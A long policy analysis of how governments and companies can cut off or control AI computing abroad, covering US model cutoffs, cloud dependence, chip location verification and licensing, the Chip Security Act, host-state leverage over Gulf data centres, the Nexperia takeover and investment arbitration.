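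Anthropic made concessions to restore access. It trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter also mentioned promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The cutoff thus gave the government leverage over a US company, whatever its effect on foreign users. The blog consensusdrift suggests that the real aim may have been to take the models offline, and that the wording about foreigners was only a way to do it. The June 26 list is some evidence against this, because it readmitted US organisations while foreign ones were still waiting.

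Some foreign users waited much longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September and still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is unclear how much of that delay the US government caused and how much Anthropic did.

According to S&P Global, Kessler also told the House committee that developers now understand BIS can restrict their models if they don't join the voluntary pre-release reviews in President Trump's June executive order. Host governments learned the same thing. The June order is the closest precedent for a Gulf ministry that uses a closed US model, and Washington had no dispute with the countries that lost access.

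### The International Criminal Court, Nayara Energy and Starlink

Earlier cases show that it can be hard to tell who decided on a cutoff. In February 2025 the US sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail, according to an Associated Press report that May and a later JusticeInfo article.

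Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also told the UK Parliament that the ICC, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect him. Chavez writes that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service entirely. If the reporting is right, Microsoft's claim that it never suspended the court's service is literally true but misleading, because the court disconnected Khan under that threat.

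In the second case, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, in July 2025, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Nayara objected that neither US nor Indian law required this and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services within days. A host on good terms with Washington could therefore still lose a US company's services because of a third government's sanctions, if the company has business to protect in that government's jurisdiction.

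SpaceX's limits on Ukraine's use of Starlink, its satellite internet service, are a clearer example of a company making the choice itself. Chavez notes that the limits required no US order, because SpaceX controlled the service and set the terms. A US government promise not to cut off a partner would not have prevented them.

### Does local hosting remove the risk?

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told governments in February 2026 that they could adopt American technology and still have AI "within your borders, under your control". Two hypothetical clusters of Nvidia chips in the same Gulf city help show how far this is true. A US cloud company runs the first, and its tenants use a closed US model. A local firm owns the second, runs it with its own management software, and uses an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone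 to download.

| Cutoff | Cluster run by a US cloud company | Cluster run by a local firm |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions on one tenant | Cloud company closes the account | Local firm can keep serving the tenant, but risks sanctions itself |
| US order against a closed model | Tenants lose the model and need another | No effect on the open-weight model |
| US order to end cloud services | Cluster stops until the owner replaces the management software | No US cloud company to receive the order |
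| Decision by the cloud company or model developer | Same effects as an order | Developer can withhold its next model but can't recall published weights |
| End of firmware and driver updates | Slow decline | Slow decline |
| No new chips or spare parts | Slow decline | Slow decline |

Both clusters are on local soil, but the first is still open to every cutoff in the table, so location alone protects very little. The second is safer because a local firm has the administrator accounts and a copy of the weights, so nobody abroad can stop it in an afternoon by closing an account. Chavez is right that even a locally owned service stays exposed if it runs on American chips and software, but that exposure takes effect over months or years unless someone can disable the chips remotely.

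The second cluster would also be at risk of a sudden stop again if the local firm took shortcuts, such as using management software that needs regular approval from a US vendor's server. Offering a closed model alongside the open one would create the same risk if tenants came to depend on it.

US cloud companies sell several compromises between these two arrangements. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which has separate governance. Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if an order forced Microsoft to stop service. Google offers a cloud that can run with no outside connection. Chavez argues that such products can slow a cutoff but can't stop one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. That is correct as a matter of law, but if a cloud has no outside connection and local staff run it, the vendor may have to stop supporting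 it but be unable to switch it off.

Using an open-weight model also means accepting weaker performance. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that China's Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results from them on these tasks. The assessment's results also cover only hacking, and the gap may be smaller for office work or translation.

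Kimi K3 also poses a political problem, because Washington could require a host to stop using Chinese models as a condition of future chip sales. A government can reduce the risk by using a US model day to day and keeping an open-weight one ready as a backup. It would then need some chips that the US cloud company doesn't manage, because a backup model is useless on a cluster that no longer accepts the government's commands.

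## Tracking and disabling chips from a distance

A host that runs its own cloud software and keeps an open-weight model on site could still lose its cluster suddenly if someone abroad could disable the chips. Nvidia says it builds no such function into its chips. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would require tracking for exported AI chips. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the bill, also wanted a law that would make advanced chips work only with a valid licence.

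People often use the term "kill switch" for several different controls. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its buyer says it is. It gives the exporter information but leaves the chip running. A usage limit slows the chip down or blocks certain jobs, and a disabling function stops the chip completely.

| Function | In products on sale | Prototypes | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
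| Verifying a chip's location | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which data centre operators install | Delay checks on Nvidia's H100 | A legal duty to track exported AI chips |
| Limiting what it may do | A limit on cryptocurrency mining in some Nvidia gaming cards from 2021 | None known on a commercial AI chip | Slowing chips remotely, blocking use outside an approved area, checking what kind of job a chip runs |
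| Disabling it | None in Nvidia's chips, by its own account | None known on a commercial AI chip | Licences that expire unless someone renews them |

### Measuring distance by signal delay

The leading method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. The message comes from a landmark server, a computer whose position the checker already knows. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, which is about as fast as a signal can travel on an ordinary network. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server:

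maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The reply time gives only a maximum distance because everything else that affects it adds time. Cables take detours, network equipment holds messages briefly, and the chip needs a moment to compute its answer. A chip in the same building as the server could take 10 milliseconds to reply on a busy network, so a slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away. A fast reply does show that it is nearby. The checker can repeat the test and keep the shortest time.

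Suppose the landmark server is in Dubai. A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 km, which rules out China because the nearest Chinese territory is more than 2,000 km away. But the chip could still be outside the UAE, since Qatar, Bahrain and much of eastern Saudi Arabia are also within 1,000 km. To tell neighbouring countries apart, the checker needs faster replies or several servers, whose circles overlap in a smaller area. Ruling out China is harder for chips in Taiwan, because Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland and a reply to a server there would have to arrive in well under 2 milliseconds.

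Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond, so even a small network delay can affect the location estimate.

### Proving which chip answered

The checker also has to know that the reply came from the right chip and not from another computer near the server. Remote attestation is meant to confirm this with a signed report from the chip that proves its identity and what software it is running.

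The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, which stays inside the chip, and certifies the matching public key. The checker sends the chip a random number. The chip uses its secret key to sign that number together with a summary of its firmware, and the checker tests the signature with the public key. Because the number is new each time, an old reply won't pass. The summary shows whether anyone has changed the firmware.

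Nvidia's recent chips can already support location checks. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, developers have demonstrated checks based on signal delay that use the H100's attestation function.

Neither the delay nor the signature shows who is using the chip. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that a chip in Singapore could be used by a US company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is even stronger in the Gulf. If the UAE took over the Abu Dhabi campus, the chips would not have moved, so they would pass every location check. Location verification can help against smuggling, but it does very little against a host that breaks the deal on its own territory.

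### How useful tracking is against smugglers

Smuggling is a large enough problem to make tracking worthwhile. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report on the subject, warned in an interview with Tavenner that all such estimates are very uncertain because they are based on the cases that investigators happened to detect.

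US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in AI chip shipments that they think are likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices follow the shipment, so they are of little use once the buyer has unpacked the servers.

Feldgoise and his colleagues compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, including satellite positioning and delay checks. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates. In every scenario, delay checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

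That is a strong result, but it comes from a model, and Feldgoise says delay checks still have "serious limitations". The checks can't prevent a theft, but they can give investigators a lead when a chip responds too slowly or stops responding. An honest owner's chip may also stop responding because it has failed or is in storage. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a check doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is reasonable for smugglers, who want to make a profit, but less reassuring for a government that wants the chips at any price.

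### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In late 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software was to be an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia released the product, Fleet Intelligence, to all customers in May 2026.

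According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the data centre operator installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It works with the H100's generation and the two later ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only the later two get the cryptographic attestation.

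The program reads data and doesn't send commands to the chips. Nvidia also says the program has no remote shutdown, according to the investor site Parameter. Customers can check this by inspecting the program's code. But they can't learn from that code what the chip's firmware could do, which is the bigger worry for a host government.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies will use it to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date.

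Cloud companies in Southeast Asia have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. No law required this of Nvidia, but it has commercial power over companies that want its next chips.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, roughly the number of GB300s that the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who put the number of its GPUs in approved countries at "tens of millions". The tool would therefore cover about 1% of them at most, although that total may include chips that nobody would use in an AI cluster.

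How much the new requirement will matter in the Gulf is unclear. G42's cloud company Core42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain both seem to count as neoclouds, while Microsoft and Amazon do not. Nvidia could end up tracking G42's chips on the Abu Dhabi campus but not those of the US companies next door.

### What Nvidia told Representative Foster

The US chip industry had argued for months that the tracking requirements proposed in Congress might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

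Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, gave MIT Technology Review a different account on 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia never put this in writing, according to Foster, and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

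Other evidence supports Foster's account, which rests on his memory of private talks about a bill he wants to pass. Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* describes a similar system that Google's parent company reportedly uses to track its own AI chips across its data centres and protect them from theft. Google's task is easier, though, because it runs those data centres and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

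The trade associations also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before any law required it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since companies can't produce that proof without deploying the technology. It is still unclear how well the checks would work against operators who want to defeat them. But Nvidia's announcement that it would require its customers to use tracking made it hard to call tracking infeasible.

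### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill that would require tracking, was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Members of both parties introduce the bill in the Senate and the House |
| July 2025 | A draft revision widens the choice of tracking methods |
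| 26 March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves the bill |
| November 2026 | The Senate's version of the defence bill includes it |
| 3 December 2026 | The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agrees to include it in the final defence package |

The committee voted on the bill in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote, but The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* lists a vote of 42 to 0. In November the bill got another push from reports linking Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the US over alleged chip smuggling.

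Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, according to Maggie Eastland in Business Standard. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it. The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers in November but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

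#### What it would require

Congress had not released the final text when Eastland wrote. She reports that the Commerce Department would have to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The original bill, as published by the House Select Committee on China, was stricter and would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days.

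The word "or" could weaken the law considerably, because a company might comply by using inventory software, which failed CSET's security test. The July revision, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted delay checks, on-site audits, and certificates from US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of their chips. If the final text does the same, Microsoft could certify its own chips in Abu Dhabi, while G42 would need audits or delay checks unless it became a US company by then.

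Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) makes clear that the Act would not let anyone disable those chips. The government would have to respond in other ways, such as prosecuting the seller or refusing the buyer's next export licence.

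The Senate bill would give the Commerce Department a year to study stronger controls, including protection against tampering and checks on what a chip is computing. The department could then require them within another two years, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. If Congress keeps those provisions, a law that begins with tracking could lead to limits on chip use by about the end of 2029.

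### Limiting what a chip may do

Geofencing is a proposed control that restricts what a chip does outside an approved area. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists it alongside satellite positioning and delay checks. Geofencing goes further because the chip's behaviour depends on the location result, so errors do more harm. If a network fault makes a lawfully installed chip look too far away, a tracking system wrongly flags it, while a geofence could slow down a hospital's computers.

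Workload verification would check what kind of job a chip is doing, such as training a large model or answering users' questions. It could detect some of the misuse that location checks miss, such as a Gulf company training a model for a banned customer. Tenants would probably resist it because it could expose trade secrets or government work.

Regulators might also want to slow down or lock a chip remotely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* treats both as future possibilities that would need new mechanisms on the chip.

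Nvidia has sold chips with a built-in usage limit before. In 2021 it made some gaming cards slower at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping that miners would leave more cards for gamers. Then it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. A government that depended on a usage limit would have to trust the manufacturer not to release software that disables it by mistake.

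### Licences that expire

Offline licensing would let a chip run only until its permit expired. The licensing authority would issue a permit for a particular chip and a set period or amount of computing, and sign it with a secret key. The chip would check the signature, start counting down, and stop working at the end unless it had received a new permit. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip would never need an internet connection; the owner could bring the new permit into the data centre on a storage device.

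A remote kill switch requires someone to send a command that reaches the chip. With offline licensing, the authority can stop a chip by not renewing its license. Cutting the cluster's network links would not help the owner, because the license's countdown would continue.

If each permit lasted 90 days and renewal dates were spread evenly, a third of the chips in a Gulf cluster would shut down within 30 days of Washington ending renewals, and all of them within 90. Large training jobs might fail sooner because they need many chips at once. An ordinary export ban would leave those chips working for the rest of their three-to-five-year lifespan.

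Offline licensing would give the exporter lasting leverage over hardware it has already delivered. Delay would be as dangerous for the host as refusal, because an official who was slow to process renewals could shut down a data centre without meaning to. Longer permits would reduce that danger and give the two governments more time to negotiate, but would weaken the exporter's threat.

Foster has wanted something similar since 2025. Reuters reported that year that his planned bill would direct regulators to write rules on tracking chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Neither Infobae nor Newsroom America says whether the chips would check the licence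 over a network or use a stored permit. Foster's party will control the House from January, which improves the bill's chances there.

Physical possession weakens all of these controls. A host government that has held thousands of chips for years, and can hire skilled engineers, is a far more capable opponent than a smuggler with a few servers. Washington could not be certain that expired permits would stop the chips on a seized campus.

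### Who would have to sign

With offline licensing, whoever signs the permits can shut off the chips by refusing to sign. The designers could change this by requiring signatures from several parties, such as the exporting state, the host state and a neutral third country, each with its own signing key.

| Rule for a valid permit | Who can stop the chips by refusing to sign |
|---|---|
| The exporting state signs | The exporting state alone |
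| All three sign | Any one of them |
| Any two sign | Any two acting together |
| Any one signs | Only all three together |

If a permit needs *m* signatures from *n* parties, then *n* − *m* + 1 of them have to refuse before the chips stop. Requiring every signature therefore lets any one party shut down the cluster. The two-of-three rule protects the host better, because Washington would have to persuade the third country that a shutdown was justified. It also protects Washington, because if Washington refused to sign, the host couldn't keep the chips running without the third country's support.

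The two-of-three rule works only if the keyholders are independent. If Nvidia held the third key instead of a neutral country, Washington could refuse to sign and order Nvidia to refuse too, which would stop the chips. If Nvidia alone could approve new firmware, an update might also replace the rule. A host would want the same rule to apply to firmware updates, although every extra signature would delay urgent security fixes.

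No chip maker is known to offer such an arrangement for AI chips. It is more promising than a switch controlled by one country, but the exporter, the host and the chip maker would each have to give up some power to adopt it.

### The case against a built-in switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that the company sold to Chinese customers. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Days later it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. It argued that hackers could use such functions to get into the chips.

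Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this because it wanted to keep its Chinese customers, but its security argument is sound. If one command could disable a whole generation of chips, an attacker who learned how to send it could shut down hospitals, banks and military systems, including American ones. Making the switch more effective against a hostile host would also increase the damage an attacker could do with it.

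The argument applies less well to offline licensing. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could issue permits to keep banned chips running, but could not use the key to stop anyone else's chips. The main danger would be that a cyberattack, a government shutdown or a mistake prevented the authority from issuing permits. Several signing parties and longer-lasting permits would reduce that risk.

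Tracking software can leak information to outsiders. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 banned Nvidia B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom because an older Nvidia monitoring tool was visible from outside the network. Lava could identify the chips but not their physical location. The discovery was useful to smuggling investigators, but a Gulf ministry wouldn't want outsiders to learn about its hardware this way.

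Buyers could also turn to other suppliers. In August 2025 the White House's Michael Kratsios confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for better location tracking, according to Taipei Times (2025). When Trump agreed that December to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to China, analysts doubted that Beijing would allow companies to buy it, partly because of such suspicions. China is an unusual customer because the US openly tries to limit its computing power. A Gulf government has less reason to expect hostility and fewer good alternatives to Nvidia. But if permits from Washington had to be renewed every few months, even a friendly host would have a strong reason to buy some of its chips from another country.

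### ASML's machines in Taiwan

The closest comparison is with the machines used to make the chips. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, and TSMC uses them in Taiwan. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. If the report is right, a supplier can remotely shut down some of the most valuable equipment in the world, and its customers have kept buying that equipment.

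TSMC had little choice but to accept a remote off switch in ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, because no other company makes them. TSMC and Taiwan's government also share the supplier's interest in the switch, since they would probably want the machines to stop if China invaded and captured them. A switch on AI chips in Abu Dhabi would be a threat to the host itself, so the host would have less reason to accept it.

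Governments can also stop ASML's machines, more slowly, by blocking the constant maintenance they need. Eastland reports that an earlier version of the Match Act, another bill in the defence package, would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. Negotiators softened the bill so that the companies would instead need US permission. Refusing permission would probably stop a printing machine much sooner than the loss of Nvidia's support would stop an AI cluster.

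## The host state's hold on power, premises and law

The host state can stop a cluster without access to its chips or software, because the cluster stands on its land and uses its electricity. It also issues building permits, decides which foreign engineers may enter the country and commands the police. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, says that customers in the Gulf now begin every conversation with sovereignty, including who has "the big kill switch" (The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026)). The host state has several ways to stop a cluster, most of them less drastic than cutting its power.

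The table lists its main options from mild to severe. The speeds are rough estimates, since each country's laws differ.

| Measure | Who orders it | How fast it works | Can the host deny or reverse it? | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher power prices or taxes | Finance ministry, energy regulator, state utility | Weeks to a year | Easy to present as ordinary policy; easy to reverse | Investors want better terms next time |
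| Delayed or refused permits | Planning and environmental authorities | At once for new buildings; at renewal for running ones | Very easy to deny; easy to reverse | Its own campus stays unfinished |
| Lower priority on the grid | Grid operator, energy ministry | Minutes to days | Deniable as a shortage for a while; easy to reverse | Lost power sales, idle chips |
| Network restrictions | Telecom regulator | Minutes to hours | Deniable as a cable fault for a short time; easy to reverse | Harm to local banks and businesses on the same links |
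| Refused staff visas | Interior ministry | Days for new staff, months for residents | Easy to deny case by case; staff who leave may not return | Lost skills |
| Legal demands for access | Courts, police, intelligence services | Hours to months | Often secret; nobody can undo the copying of data | Foreign customers leave if they find out |
| Compulsory management | Minister or court | One day on paper, longer in practice | Public; the host can withdraw the order but not its effects | Retaliation, loss of foreign support |
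| Expropriation | Government or parliament | One day to take the site, years to settle the bill | Public and very hard to reverse | Compensation, loss of suppliers, fewer investors |

### Bills, permits and visas

Governments already use the milder measures for ordinary reasons, and *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes two examples. Illinois announced a two-year suspension of tax incentives for new data centers, starting in July 2026. Ireland's utility regulator stopped new grid connections around Dublin in 2021 and allowed them again only in December 2025, on condition that new data centers have generators or batteries to match the power they draw. Neither government was trying to put pressure on another state, but a host that wanted to could take the same steps and give the same reasons.

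If a host state gives a false reason for halting a project, that reason becomes harder to defend as time passes. When Ontario halted offshore wind projects, it said the science was uncertain. An international tribunal later found that the province had done relatively little to resolve that uncertainty while the investor, Windstream, remained in legal limbo. The tribunal awarded the company 25.2 million Canadian dollars.

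The UAE would find it hard to use taxes or power prices against US tenants of the Abu Dhabi campus, because G42 would probably receive the bill. It could put more direct pressure on them by having G42 raise the rent. In September 2026, OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Without a lease, its rent is still open to negotiation.

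Cutting the electricity works much faster. Batteries keep a data center running for a few minutes while its generators start. The generators run until their fuel is gone, and the host can also stop the fuel trucks. It could instead halve the electricity supply and blame a heatwave, which would force the operator to choose which tenants to serve. AI developers save the progress of long training jobs at intervals, so a short power cut sets training back by hours or days. A service that answers users' questions stops at once.

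Network restrictions mainly hurt tenants whose users are abroad. In 2024, damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to *If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Yemen's Houthis denied cutting them. A host that restricted a tenant's network could exploit similar doubt about the cause for a few days, but it would struggle to explain why the fault affected only one company.

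Visa restrictions would hurt the UAE in particular. Only about 15% of its AI talent was educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the US, according to a workforce report cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The UAE could refuse a few visas as a signal, but broad restrictions would also deprive G42 and other local employers of workers.

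### Access orders and takeovers

A host government may also want to see or control what the computers are doing. Many states can legally compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that even close allies' laws may conflict with US interests. The cloud company may be unable to comply if the tenant has encrypted the data and kept the key. A host that cuts power or revokes a visa can reverse the decision within a day, but if the company hands over a copy of a model's weights, no later agreement can undo the disclosure.

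Control of a data center could also let a host watch its tenants' work, a risk that the consultant Jesse Marks called the "panopticon effect" when he spoke to EnterpriseAM. Tenants may therefore worry about secret access even if the host never issues an order.

Under compulsory management, the company keeps its property but a minister or an administrator makes the decisions. Expropriation takes the property itself, either openly or by indirect means that leave the owner with a worthless title. After local protests, for example, Peru revoked the decree that a silver mining project depended on, and a tribunal ruled in *Bear Creek v. Peru* that this was indirect expropriation. Refusing one essential permit can therefore have the same legal result as seizing the property by force.

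Quinn Emanuel considers outright nationalization unusual in established markets and indirect interference more common. One reason is that a seizure ends the supplier's cooperation, and it is uncertain what the host could do with the chips without that cooperation. A government that only wants better terms has little reason to nationalize.

### The Dutch takeover at Nexperia

In 2025, the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia doesn't rent out computing. It has its head office in Nijmegen and makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, many of them in China. The Dutch government (2025) accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity.

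| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Economy minister Vincent Karremans takes the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions |
| 4 October 2025 | China blocks exports of Nexperia's finished products |
| 7–13 October 2025 | An Amsterdam court suspends Zhang and moves all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator |
| 19 November 2025 | Karremans suspends his order after talks with China, which has eased the export block |
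| 11 February 2026 | The court orders a formal investigation; its own measures stay in force |
| May 2026 | Wingtech sues Nexperia and three executives in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) |
| August 2026 | A Chinese court freezes Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029 |
| November 2026 | The Amsterdam court restricts Wingtech further, with penalties of up to €300 million |

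Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch minister had invoked since 1952. His order let normal production continue. The Dutch government and Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* both explain that the court acted separately, after individual board members asked it to investigate the company. This mattered later because the minister could withdraw his own order but not the court's.

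China's export block began four days after the order and caused shortages for carmakers and electronics companies, which had no part in the dispute (IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026)). The minister suspended his order after only 50 days. The Dutch government called the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill, but the shortages had also given it a reason to settle.

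Nexperia remained split after the order was suspended. Its Chinese units had stopped taking instructions from the head office in Nijmegen in October 2025, and Nexperia says it has no control over them today. They have since been finding Chinese suppliers for the silicon wafers they used to get from Europe. Wingtech's sales fell by more than 90% in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

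The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when the court-appointed officials were seeking investors for a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech said the officials had proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny planning to divide the company (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia has also sued Wingtech for $2 billion, and Wingtech calls the officials' conduct "an expropriation" of its investment (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, from Chinese state media).

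A Gulf government that took over a US cloud company's local subsidiary would start from a weaker position than the Dutch government did with Nexperia, because the Dutch controlled that company's global head office. An administrator in Abu Dhabi would control the local staff, contracts and bank accounts, but most of the engineers who maintain the cloud software would be abroad and answer to the parent company. The US could retaliate at least as fast as China did over Nexperia, by ordering the parent to stop supporting the site.

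### What an investor can claim afterwards

A foreign investor can sue in the host state's courts, but they may be reluctant to rule against their government. The investor may also have a claim under an investment treaty, in which two or more states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to pay compensation for expropriation. The United Nations counts at least 2,608 such agreements in force. Most let the investor take the state to international arbitration, where a panel of arbitrators decides the case instead of a national judge.

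Whether a company can bring a treaty claim depends on its nationality and what it owns. The United States has a bilateral investment treaty with Bahrain but none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so a US company investing in either of those two countries would probably need to use a subsidiary in a third country that has a treaty with the host state. The company has to set this up early, because a tribunal may reject its claim if it restructured once the dispute was foreseeable. G42, the probable owner of Stargate UAE's buildings and chips, would not normally have a treaty claim against its own country. OpenAI could claim only for its own investment, such as its contract rights or any equipment it owned.

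The state can argue in its defense that it acted for national security or another legitimate public purpose. Tribunals are more likely to side with an investor that relied on a specific written promise than with one that relied on a general law. Spain, for example, guaranteed fixed prices for renewable electricity and then cut them between 2010 and 2014. Foreign investors have brought more than 50 cases and won most of those decided so far, but some tribunals sided with Spain where investors had relied only on the general scheme.

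Even a company with a strong arbitration claim against the host state usually wins money rather than an order to reconnect the power, and payment can take longer than the chips last. In 2011 Germany decided to close its nuclear plants early. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion and settled for €1.425 billion in 2021. Huawei began a case against Sweden in January 2022 over its exclusion from the country's 5G network, and the case was still pending in mid-2026. A tribunal can ask a state to hold off while it hears a case, but it cannot force anyone to restore power.

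Most states eventually pay. The World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, studied its awards up to the end of 2021 and found that about 90% of damages awards with a known outcome ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. Collecting the rest can be very slow. Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year. A German investor, Franz Sedelmayer, pursued Russian property through the courts of several countries for a decade and recovered only part of his award. Courts generally let creditors seize a state's commercial property but not its embassies or other government property, so finding something to seize may be harder than winning the case.

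Even Quinn Emanuel, which earns fees from disputes like these, warns that a treaty claim cannot replace protections in the contract and the financing. Wingtech's experience supports the warning. The company estimates the damage from the Dutch intervention at more than $8 billion, but legal experts quoted by Techzine doubt that it could recover the full amount. Accounts differ on whether arbitration has formally begun. Wolters Kluwer's legal blog mentions a reported notice of arbitration, while The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* describes the treaty claim as a possible later step.

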